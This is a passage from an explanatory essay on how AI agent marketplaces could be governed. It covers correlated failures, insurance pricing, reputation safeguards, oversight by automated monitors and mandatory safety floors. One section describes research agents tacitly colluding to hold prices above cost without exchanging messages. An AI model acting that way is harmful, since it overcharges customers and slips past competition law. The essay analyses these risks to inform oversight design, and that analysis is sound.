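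Companies have published little that would let outsiders check their practice. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents that predates the 2026 guidance, found agent-specific safety documents for only 4. Developers of the other 26 may have tested their agents without publishing anything, but unpublished tests are of little use to buyers or insurers.

### Risks that no participant controls

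Some losses come from many agents acting reasonably at once, but rules about who pays assume that somebody caused the loss. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues compare such losses to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in US share prices. They expect a "sandbox economy", a set of linked markets where agents trade, to emerge without anyone planning it. They also expect it to be highly permeable, meaning that events inside it easily affect the human economy.

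Dependence on a few models is one way that many agents can fail at once. Suppose 1,000 people buy reports in a week, each report has a 1% chance of a serious error, and each error costs $500. If the errors are independent, about 10 reports go wrong in a typical week, and more than 20 go wrong less than once in 500 weeks. If all the research agents use the same model and fail on the same misleading source, there is a 1% chance each week that all 1,000 reports go wrong. The average loss is $5,000 a week in both cases. An insurer that charged $10 per report would collect $10,000 a week, which would almost always cover the losses in the first case. In the second case, it would cover only a fiftieth of the $500,000 loss in a week when the reports failed.

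Safeguards can make such a failure worse. Tomašev and colleagues want software to cancel an agent's credentials when its reputation suddenly drops. If the agent is a popular supplier, thousands of jobs would need a new agent at once, and the next supplier could fail under the load. They therefore suggest waiting periods before new bids, slower changes to reputation scores and higher fees for repeatedly reassigning a task.

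Agents can collude even when each one works as intended. Suppose three research agents each charge $8 for a report that costs $6 to produce. If each has learned that the others immediately match any price cut, none of them gains by charging $7, and customers keep paying $8. The agents can do this without exchanging messages about prices, which matters because US competition law generally punishes agreements to fix prices, but not parallel pricing alone.

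Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight for markets that move at this speed. Automated monitors would flag suspicious activity, a second set of automated systems could freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. The monitors would have to run on different models from the traders, or they might miss the same problems. Agents could also use a separate currency with limited exchange into ordinary money, which would slow the spread of a crash. The paper acknowledges, however, that a completely sealed-off market would be useless.

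The case for these measures rests mainly on analogy with financial markets. Neither paper measures how often agents collude or fail together in a real agent marketplace, so it is too early to say how strict the measures should be.

### Mandatory minimums and their cost

Tomašev and colleagues worry that competition will drive out safety checks, because agents can win work by being faster and cheaper. This is one reason they want "safety floors", which are compulsory checks for sensitive tasks. B could spend $1.50 per report on checking five of C's figures, but it would risk losing customers to a rival that skips the check and charges $6.50. If both have to make the check, the rival can't undercut B by skipping it.

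Floors also raise prices, and they can protect large companies from new competitors. The effect on competition depends on whether a cost is charged per report or fixed. A $1.50 check costs every seller the same per report. But suppose the rules also require an annual audit and round-the-clock staff to handle incidents, at $50,000 a year. B sells 24 reports a day, or 8,760 a year, so this adds $5.71 to each report and wipes out its $2 profit. A company that sells a hundred times as many would pay less than 6 cents per report.

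Bouzoukas thinks that minimum duties needn't shut out small marketplaces, as long as compliance doesn't become a proprietary badge. This is plausible for publisher checks and access disclosures, which software can largely handle, but less convincing for a kill switch that has to work at any hour. Small marketplaces could share an incident service, though they would then all depend on the same provider.

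Lawmakers could scale the minimum requirements to the harm a job could cause. A one-dollar lookup of public data might need only a record of who sold it, while an agent that sends confidential files or moves large sums would need stronger checks and proof of insurance. The threshold for these stronger requirements would have to count related jobs together, or a seller could avoid them by splitting a $500 market study into 500 one-dollar lookups.
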